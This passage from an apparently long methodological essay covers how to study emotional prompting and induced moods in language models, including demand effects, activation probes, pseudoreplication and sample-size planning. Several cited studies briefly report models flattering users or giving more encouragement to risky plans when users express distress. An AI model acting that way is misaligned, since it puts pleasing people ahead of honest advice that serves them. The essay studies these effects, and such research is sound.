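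A better option is a prompt that looks like everyday use, such as a user mentioning a frightening drive and then asking what to charge for an old bicycle. This resembles a natural field experiment, in which economists observe people who don't know they are in a study. But the fear belongs to the user, and a helpful assistant might suggest a different price out of consideration for them. Such a prompt is useful for testing how a model treats a frightened user, but it doesn't isolate the effect of an induced mood.

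Suspicion probes are questions at the end of a session about what the participant thought was going on. Orne described a "pact of ignorance" that makes these probes less effective with human participants. Participants do not want to admit knowledge that would disqualify their data, and experimenters do not want to lose the data. An experimenter repeating Asch's study might ask, "You didn't realize that the other fellows were confederates, did you?", and gladly accept a no.

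Asking a model whether it suspected a test produces another self-report, with the same problems as its anxiety score. The question also suggests to the model that the prompt was a test. As a control, the researcher can give the finished transcript and the same question to a copy of the model that did not produce the transcript. If that copy gives the same reply, the original reply is evidence only of what a reader can infer from the transcript. Excluding runs in which the model reported suspicion would then remove data without removing the influence of suspicion.

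Asking a model to guess the hypothesis is more useful for comparing prompts. Before the main experiment, researchers can show each prompt to separate copies of the model and count how often they guess correctly. If the story affects prices only in versions where the hypothesis is easy to guess, demand is a likely explanation. If the effect is the same in versions where copies rarely guess it, that explanation is weaker, though a model may respond to a cue that it doesn't mention when asked.

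### Physiology and internal activations

Psychologists sometimes measure heart rate or skin conductance because people cannot easily fake them. But a lie-detection experiment by Gustafson and Orne shows that what participants want can affect these measures too. The researchers told one group that only psychopaths and habitual liars could fool a lie detector, so these participants would presumably want the machine to catch them. They told the other group that highly intelligent, mature people could fool it. Each participant then kept a number secret while the researchers measured skin responses.

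The two groups responded alike on the first trial. The researchers then told randomly chosen participants that the machine had detected them and told the others that it had not. On the next trial, participants showed smaller responses to the hidden number if they had got the result they hoped for, and larger ones if they had not. This happened whether they had hoped to fool the machine or to be detected, so a bodily response can depend on how the participant views the experiment.

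In place of heart rate, a researcher with access to a model's internals can record an emotion vector's activity just before the questionnaire or the price question. This doesn't require asking the model about feelings, and it can show whether the activity lasts through unrelated text. The researcher should take the same reading after the neutral text and the placebo induction. Emotion vectors also respond to the emotions of other speakers and fictional characters, so a high reading after a frightening story may mean only that the model has represented the narrator's fear.

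Researchers can go further by weakening the vector while leaving the story in place. If the price then returns to its neutral level, the vector probably produces at least part of the story's effect. Strengthening a vector is less informative, because a direction can change behaviour when researchers push it without being the main cause of that behaviour in normal use. Williams reports that Gilg and colleagues found a direction that tracked which tasks a model preferred, and that strengthening it in Gemma-3-27B could make the model choose a task it would otherwise avoid. Removing the direction left the model's natural choices almost unchanged, and steering had no effect in a larger Qwen model.

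Researchers who can use a model only through a company's interface lack even this partial substitute, because they can see the model's text but not its activations.

### Measuring mood and behaviour in separate copies

Asking participants about their mood before a task draws their attention to it, but the mood may be gone by the time the task is over. With a model, the researcher can avoid this choice by saving the conversation after the induction and continuing it in separate copies, one with the anxiety questionnaire and the other with the bicycle task. Both copies contain the same story and any reply the model has already written, but the model can't infer the purpose of one measure from the other.

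The researcher can use both measures in some copies of the conversation, varying which comes first, to see how much the questionnaire changes the price. If the frightening story affects the price only when the questionnaire comes first, the questions about anxiety are part of the cause. A human study can estimate this effect only by comparing different people, whereas these copies are identical up to the split.

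Splitting the run means no single continuation has both an anxiety score and a price. The researcher can still continue each saved conversation several times with each measure and compare the averages. If the conversations with the highest anxiety scores also produce the largest price changes, the two effects may have a common cause, such as an especially gloomy reply from the model before the split.

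### Attributing the story to someone else

Emotional text can affect a model through its subject and tone, or because the model answers as the narrator. To test for the second effect, the researcher can rewrite the story in the third person, changing "I lost control of the car" to "Maya lost control of the car" and so on, and then ask how the model itself feels. If the first-person version raised the model's score because it was answering as the narrator, the third-person version should raise it less. A separate copy of the model can rate Maya's anxiety to check that the rewritten story is still frightening.

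If the first-person and third-person versions of the story raise the score equally, the increase probably doesn't come from the model taking the narrator's place, though the story's general tone may still be responsible. People become sad when they watch films about strangers, so the same result in human participants would not rule out a real mood.

The same change is useful for activations. Williams distinguishes having a pleasant or unpleasant state from attributing one to somebody else, and uses "mineness" for the quality that only the first has. Han and colleagues, whose study he assesses, trained a small model to find rewarding tiles in a maze and avoid penalised ones, and found a direction in its activations that tracked how well it was doing. Williams suggests testing whether the same direction tracks another player's success when the model only watches. If it does, activity along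 that direction cannot by itself show that the good or bad state is the model's own.

### Deleting the story but keeping the model's output

In a film study, the film has ended before participants start the next task. The nearest equivalent for a model is to give it the story, ask it to write a short piece on a dull subject, such as how to store flour, and then delete the story. The researcher then asks the bicycle question with only the piece about flour left in the context. If the price effect disappears, it depended on the story still being in the context.

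If the effect remains after the story is deleted, the model's own writing must have carried it, because the model recomputes everything from the remaining text. For instance, its piece about flour may contain more warnings than usual. The researcher can give that piece to a different model that never received the story. If that model's prices change in the same way, the influence is in wording that other models can also respond to.

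With an open-weight model, the researcher can also test whether the story has an effect that is not carried by the words of the piece about flour. The model computes the KV cache entries for the flour piece while the story is still in its context. The researcher can then remove the story's entries, keep those for the flour piece, and compare the result with a run that recomputes the flour piece without the story. Removing part of the cache may disturb the model in other ways, so the neutral story needs the same treatment. Any remaining effect could come from something like a mood, or from a stored record that the earlier text was frightening.

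### Splitting up a 23-point rise

The following numbers are invented. They are average scores on a state anxiety questionnaire that runs from 20 to 80.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 35 |
| Placebo induction: neutral text with the instruction to feel anxious | 52 |
| Full induction: frightening story with the same instruction | 58 |

The full induction raises the score by 58 − 35 = 23 points. The instruction alone produces 52 − 35 = 17 of them, or about three-quarters. Adding the frightening story to the instruction produces the remaining 58 − 52 = 6 points. With 20 items scored from 1 to 4, six points could mean that the model moved six answers up by one step.

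Attributing 17 points to the instruction and 6 to the story assumes that their effects add, so that the story would raise the score by the same amount without the instruction. The fourth condition, the frightening story with no instruction, tests this assumption. Suppose it gives a score of 55. The story alone then adds 20 points and the instruction alone adds 17, so together they should give 35 + 20 + 17 = 72, but the full induction gives only 58. No single figure describes the story's contribution, because it is 20 points without the instruction and 6 with it.

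The influences could overlap like this because both lead the model to answer as an anxious person, so once one has done so, the other has less left to change. A frightening story could instead increase compliance with the instruction by making it seem more reasonable, as Velten's gloomy statements may have done for people. Some of the 6 points would then come from the instruction.

Even if the story itself caused all 6 points, they would not show that the model felt a mood. The story gives the model details about how a frightened person feels that the placebo lacks, and the model could use them to report the narrator's state, portray a frightened character or work out the answer the researcher wants. If the 6 points remained in the third-person version and after the story was deleted, some of these explanations would be less likely. But the score would still consist of questionnaire answers,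 and even if the model had an internal state that worked like a mood, it would not necessarily feel it.

The subtraction shows only that the researcher can get most of the rise without the frightening story, not that the other 17 points are fake. A person who tries to feel anxious because an experimenter asks may become anxious, and the placebo can't rule out something similar in a model.

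## Stimuli, sample size and analysis

A six-point difference in anxiety scores can more easily arise by chance when the averages come from fewer independent observations. Mood researchers have sometimes miscounted these observations. When an experimenter projects Velten statements onto a screen, everyone in the room receives the same mood induction. Sinclair, Mark and colleagues (1994), in *Toward a Multiple-Method View of Mood Induction*, pointed out that researchers often assigned whole groups to a mood in this way but analysed the participants as if they had assigned each one separately.

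Suppose 20 people read sad statements together on Monday and 20 others read neutral ones on Tuesday. Someone who giggles through the Monday session may affect everybody there. A statistical test that treats all 40 people as independent will then too often show an effect of mood where there is none. Sinclair and colleagues changed the Velten procedure so that they could randomly assign different moods to people in the same session. The new version still induced the moods, and with an added incubation period the change lasted up to 35 minutes.

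### Hundreds of answers to one prompt

This mistake is even easier to make with a language model. A researcher can give a model one frightening story, sample 500 bicycle prices, do the same with one neutral story, and report 1,000 "participants". But all 500 prices from a story share its details, just as people tested in the same room share its conditions. If the frightening story happens to mention an unpaid bill, that could affect all 500 of its prices.

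The 500 answers still support a narrower claim. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that answers from fresh conversations may be independent draws from one model's responses to one prompt. They can show precisely how this model responds to this story, but not how it responds to frightening stories in general, which is usually what the researcher wants to know. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes a single response from the experimental unit, the smallest thing that researchers sample or manipulate independently. Treating the responses as separate participants is called pseudoreplication. In a study of emotional prompts, the experimental unit is normally the text.

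The design effect measures how much this matters. If a study has *m* answers per prompt and the correlation between answers to the same prompt is *ρ*, then

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

The correlation is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if all the answers to a prompt are identical. The effective number of independent observations is the total number of answers divided by the design effect. The table shows four ways to collect 500 answers, with an assumed correlation of 0.2.

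| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Design effect | Effective observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100.8 | 5 |
| 10 | 50 | 10.8 | 46 |
| 100 | 5 | 1.8 | 278 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 500 |

Collecting more answers to the same ten prompts hardly helps, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of prompts divided by the correlation between answers to the same prompt (10 / 0.2 = 50).

The real correlation will depend on the model and the task, so researchers should measure it. Keough (2026) did so in *The Granularity Gap*, an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models. The correlation among answers to the same prompt was 0.171, so 8,830 answers to 350 prompts were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. Confidence intervals calculated without accounting for this would have been about 2.3 times too narrow. The answers to each prompt came from eight models under three sets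 of instructions, which probably made them more varied than repeated answers from one model. The correlation could well be higher in an emotional-prompting study that uses one model.

### Clark's argument about language

Herbert Clark, a psycholinguist (not the Clark who assessed the Velten procedure), made a more general version of this argument in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies the argument to claims about GPT-4 and explains it with a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random and finds that the nouns score significantly higher on some measure. Another picks different words and finds that the verbs do. Both results may hold up when new participants see the same words, because each may be true of the words on its list, but neither justifies a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general.

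Clark's remedy was to treat the words as a random sample of the language, just as psychologists already treated participants as a random sample of people. For emotional prompts, the corresponding statistical model is

*yᵢⱼ* = *a* + *bxᵢ* + *uᵢ* + *eᵢⱼ*,

where *yᵢⱼ* is answer *j* to text *i*, and *xᵢ* is 1 for a frightening text and 0 for a neutral one. The effect of interest is *b*. The term *uᵢ* covers whatever is peculiar to the text, and *eᵢⱼ* covers the variation between answers to the same text. If these two terms have variances *τ*² and *σ*², the average of *k* texts with *m* answers each has a squared standard error of

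*τ*²/*k* + *σ*²/(*km*).

Sampling more answers reduces only the second part. To reduce the first, the researcher needs more texts.

Suppose anxiety scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the correlation within texts is again 0.2, so that *τ*² is 20 and *σ*² is 80. Each condition has 500 answers, and the averages differ by 3 points. If the researcher treats all the answers as independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.6 points, and the difference seems very unlikely to be due to chance. With ten texts per condition, the correct standard error is 2.1 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 100 texts per condition, it is 0.85 points, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

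Ignoring the variation between texts can greatly increase the rate of false positives. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect and found that, in extreme cases, false positives were at least ten times as common as they should have been. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, at least half of the experiments in those cases would appear to show an effect.

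Matched stories simplify the analysis. If each story about a frightening drive has an uneventful version, the researcher can average the answers to each story, subtract one average from the other, and analyse one difference per pair. Lin recommends paired comparisons because they remove the effect of the shared topic, and notes that averaging first is equivalent to fitting a multilevel model when every text has the same number of answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that misbehave broadly after narrow training, also calculates nearly all its statistics within prompts first and then across them. In one of its measurements, counting every answer separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

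### The texts in two published studies

Clark's remedy assumes that the texts are a fair sample of the kind the researcher wants to describe. The anxious texts that Coda-Forno and colleagues used represent, at best, what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write when someone asks what makes them anxious. Texts by different writers about different events would support a broader claim.

The regression in that study let effects vary between the six language models, but the researchers don't describe doing the same for texts or bias questions. The link they found between anxiety scores and bias was modest, and it may be even weaker if a few unusual texts produced it.

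Shin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, used even fewer situations. They asked six commercial models for advice about risky plans, such as quitting a job to write full-time with about 500 followers and $75 a month in writing income. The user gave the same facts over the same number of turns, either plainly or with expressions of burnout, loneliness and desperation. On a 100-point scale, the models' encouragement averaged 18.6 for the plain version and 31.5 for the emotional one. The study varied the user's emotion rather than trying to induce a mood in the model, but using so few situations creates the same statistical problem.

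The study had 324 conversations but only three scenarios. The main analysis treated the models as a random sample, but not the scenarios. The emotional version received more encouragement in all three scenarios, but if emotion had no general effect and the differences were equally likely to go either way, this would still happen one time in eight. The result is therefore good evidence about these three conversations but weaker evidence about distressed users in general.

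The same argument applies to outcomes. Asking only for the price of a bicycle tests one object, and something about bicycles may interact with the stories. It would be better to ask for the prices of many unrelated objects and let the effect vary in the analysis between objects as well as between texts.

### Planning the number of texts

Comparing two separate groups of texts requires roughly 16/*d*² effective observations in each condition, where *d* is the expected effect in standard deviations, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the 5 per cent level. An effect of 0.4 requires about 100. If answers to the same text have a correlation of 0.2 and each text receives five answers, that means 180 answers to 36 texts in each condition. Ten texts can't provide more than 50 effective observations, however many answers each receives. Matched pairs may need fewer, depending on how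 much the effect varies between pairs.

Lin warns that models often give less varied answers than people, which makes standardised effects look large. In the water-bottle experiment, sad students paid $1.07 more. Prices had a standard deviation of about $2.70, so the effect was 0.40 standard deviations. If a model's prices had a standard deviation of only $0.50, the same difference would be more than two standard deviations. Lowering the temperature could increase the standardised effect without changing the average prices much. Studies should therefore report the difference in dollars too, and plan the sample from a pilot with the same model and settings.

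### Paraphrases, item order and temperature

Ten paraphrases of one car accident are not ten independent stories, because they describe the same event, but they can help check whether a result depends on wording. Lin cites a study in which models' moral judgements changed dramatically after trivial changes in format, such as replacing "Case 1" with "(A)". If a frightening story loses its effect when the researcher rewords it slightly, fear is an unlikely explanation for that effect.

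*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) argues that a single answer may be untypical of what a prompt produces, so comparing one answer from each of two wordings can't separate the effect of the wording from chance variation. A study with hundreds of texts and one answer to each can still estimate an average effect, but it can't show which texts had unusual effects. A few answers per text are a reasonable compromise.

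Questionnaires need similar checks. An anxiety scale may include reversed items such as "I feel calm", where agreement lowers the score. If a model simply picks higher numbers after a long story, it will appear more anxious on the ordinary items and less anxious on the reversed ones. Lin describes research in which models' answers to personality questionnaires grouped mainly by scoring direction rather than by trait. Other models agreed both that they were introverts and that they were extroverts. Researchers should report ordinary and reversed items separately. If the model sees all the items in one conversation, researchers should also vary their order, and the answers together form one questionnaire score.

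There is no standard choice of temperature. Of the 12 published experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed, three set it to 0 and five to 1 for OpenAI's GPT models, while two tried several values and found no significant differences. Using each model's default doesn't standardize the temperature, because the defaults ranged from 0.3 to 1 across the four models Wang and colleagues tested.

Repeated answers at temperature 0 can still vary slightly for technical reasons, but their correlation approaches 1, so the effective sample size is close to the number of prompts. If the interface shows the probability of each answer option, the researcher can multiply each option's score by its probability and add the results instead of sampling repeatedly. This gives the average that a very large sample would approach, but it still describes only one text.

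### Models and versions

An effect in one model need not appear in another, even one from the same company. In Shin and colleagues' study, emotional expressions increased encouragement by 14.8 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 but did not change it significantly in Claude Opus 4.8. To support a claim about language models in general, a researcher should test several model families and report each model separately.

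Adding two or three model families doesn't make the sample representative. Lin suggests that researchers need around 20 models to get stable estimates of how much an effect varies between models. With fewer than five, they should treat the results as a description of those models only.

Companies also update models without changing the public name. Lin cites research that found the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 performed substantially differently. A study should record the exact version, the dates and all the settings, and keep the raw answers. It should also run the conditions in random order. If the neutral prompts run on Monday and the frightening ones on Friday, an update between those days could be mistaken for an effect of fear, much as a disturbance in one group session could be mistaken for an effect of mood.

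Keeping the raw answers helps reveal technical failures. In Shin and colleagues' first round, Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies broke off after a median of 46 characters, and GPT-5.5 returned some empty ones. Both models seemed unaffected by emotion until the researchers fixed the settings and collected the answers again.

### Choosing outcomes and moderators in advance

Running another variation of a model experiment costs little, so a researcher can test four emotions on six models with three outcomes. That makes 72 comparisons, of which three or four on average would be significant at the 0.05 level by chance if emotion had no effect. The researcher can limit this problem by preregistering the study, which means recording the main outcome, the prompts and the analysis before collecting data.

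Lin recommends choosing one or a few main comparisons and correcting for their number. In the Holm procedure, for example, the smallest of three p-values must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05, and testing stops at the first failure. Everything else counts as exploratory. Researchers should also disclose prompts they tried and abandoned. Since prompts need some trial and error, Lin suggests registering the development of the materials first and the final experiment afterwards.

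The same plan should specify any moderators, because after a null result a researcher can search through the models' size, company and type of training for one, just as psychologists have searched through participants' traits. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggested that RLHF might explain why four models had lower baseline anxiety scores than the other two. Only those two models lacked RLHF, and they also differed from the others in many other ways, so a new study would need to test this idea. To establish a moderator, researchers have to compare the effects directly, because a significant effect in one model and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the two effects differ.

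### Small effects and uninformative nulls

An equivalence test helps to show whether a non-significant result means that the effect is negligible or only that the study was too small. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, such as a $3 change in the price of a bicycle, and then tests whether the data can rule out both a fall and a rise of $3 or more. At the 5 per cent level, this is the same as checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −$3 and +$3.

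Suppose the estimated effect is $1. If the interval runs from −$0.50 to $2.50, the result is non-significant and any effect is probably too small to matter. If it runs from −$6 to $8, the result is also non-significant, but the study provides almost no evidence about whether the story changes prices. An effect can also be significant but negligible, for example with an interval from $0.20 to $1.80.

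The researcher has to set the limit before seeing the results, because afterwards they could choose one that the data happen to satisfy. A strict limit requires a large study. An 80 per cent chance of ruling out effects of 0.2 standard deviations when the true effect is zero requires about 430 effective observations per condition. With five answers per text and a correlation of 0.2, that is about 155 texts. The gambling study by Ho and colleagues, with 18 runs per condition, was far too small for this.

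Shin and colleagues came close to an equivalence argument for Claude Opus 4.8. Its encouragement fell by 3.1 points when the user expressed distress (95% CI −8.1 to 1.6). They point out that this interval excludes the increases of 10.4 to 22.6 points they estimated for the other five models. That is more informative than the p-value of 0.44, but it doesn't show that emotion had no effect on Opus. If a change of 5 points would matter, the data can't rule out a fall of that size. The interval also comes from 18 answers per condition to the same three scenarios, so it may be too narrow for a claim about other situations.

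### A checklist for published studies

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026) provides general reporting standards that a group of researchers agreed on. A reader can ask more specific questions about a study of emotional prompting. The first two matter most, because collecting more answers can't make up for having too few texts.

- How many different emotional texts did the researchers use, where did the texts come from, and can readers see them all?
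- Does the analysis allow for similarity among answers to the same text, and does the study report the correlation?
- Did the researchers include matched neutral texts and a condition with no text?
- Did they test more than one object or question, vary the wording and order, and report reversed items separately?
- Which model versions did they use, on which dates and at what temperature, and did they run the conditions in random order?
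- How many refusals, empty replies and cut-off answers did each condition produce, and what did the researchers do with them?
- Which outcomes and moderators did they choose in advance, and what else did they try?
- Do they report the effect for each model in the original units, with a confidence interval?
- If they found no effect, how large an effect can the data rule out?
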